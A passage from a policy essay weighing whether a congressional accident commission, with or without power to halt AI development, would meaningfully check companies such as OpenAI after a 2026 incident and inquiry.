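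AI development already continues without a licence. OpenAI restarted its work several times in 2026 on its own authority. When Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, the presidential adviser David Sacks told developers to "go ahead" and stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission". A commission backed by a halt in development would make restarting slower and more public than it is now. It could also strengthen the case against continuing, as the July inquiry did for people who wanted a slowdown.

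That reply depends heavily on the halt. If Congress created the commission but no power to stop work, the developer could resume at once and still cite the inquiry as proof that it was acting responsibly. The sceptics would then be mostly right, although the public would learn more than it did in 2026.

Even with a halt, an accident commission is a poor place to decide whether companies should keep building more capable systems. One incident offers too little evidence, as Pigford and Haggerty argued about nuclear power in 1979. Baird's policy commission would be a better place, but Congress would have to add this question to her four.
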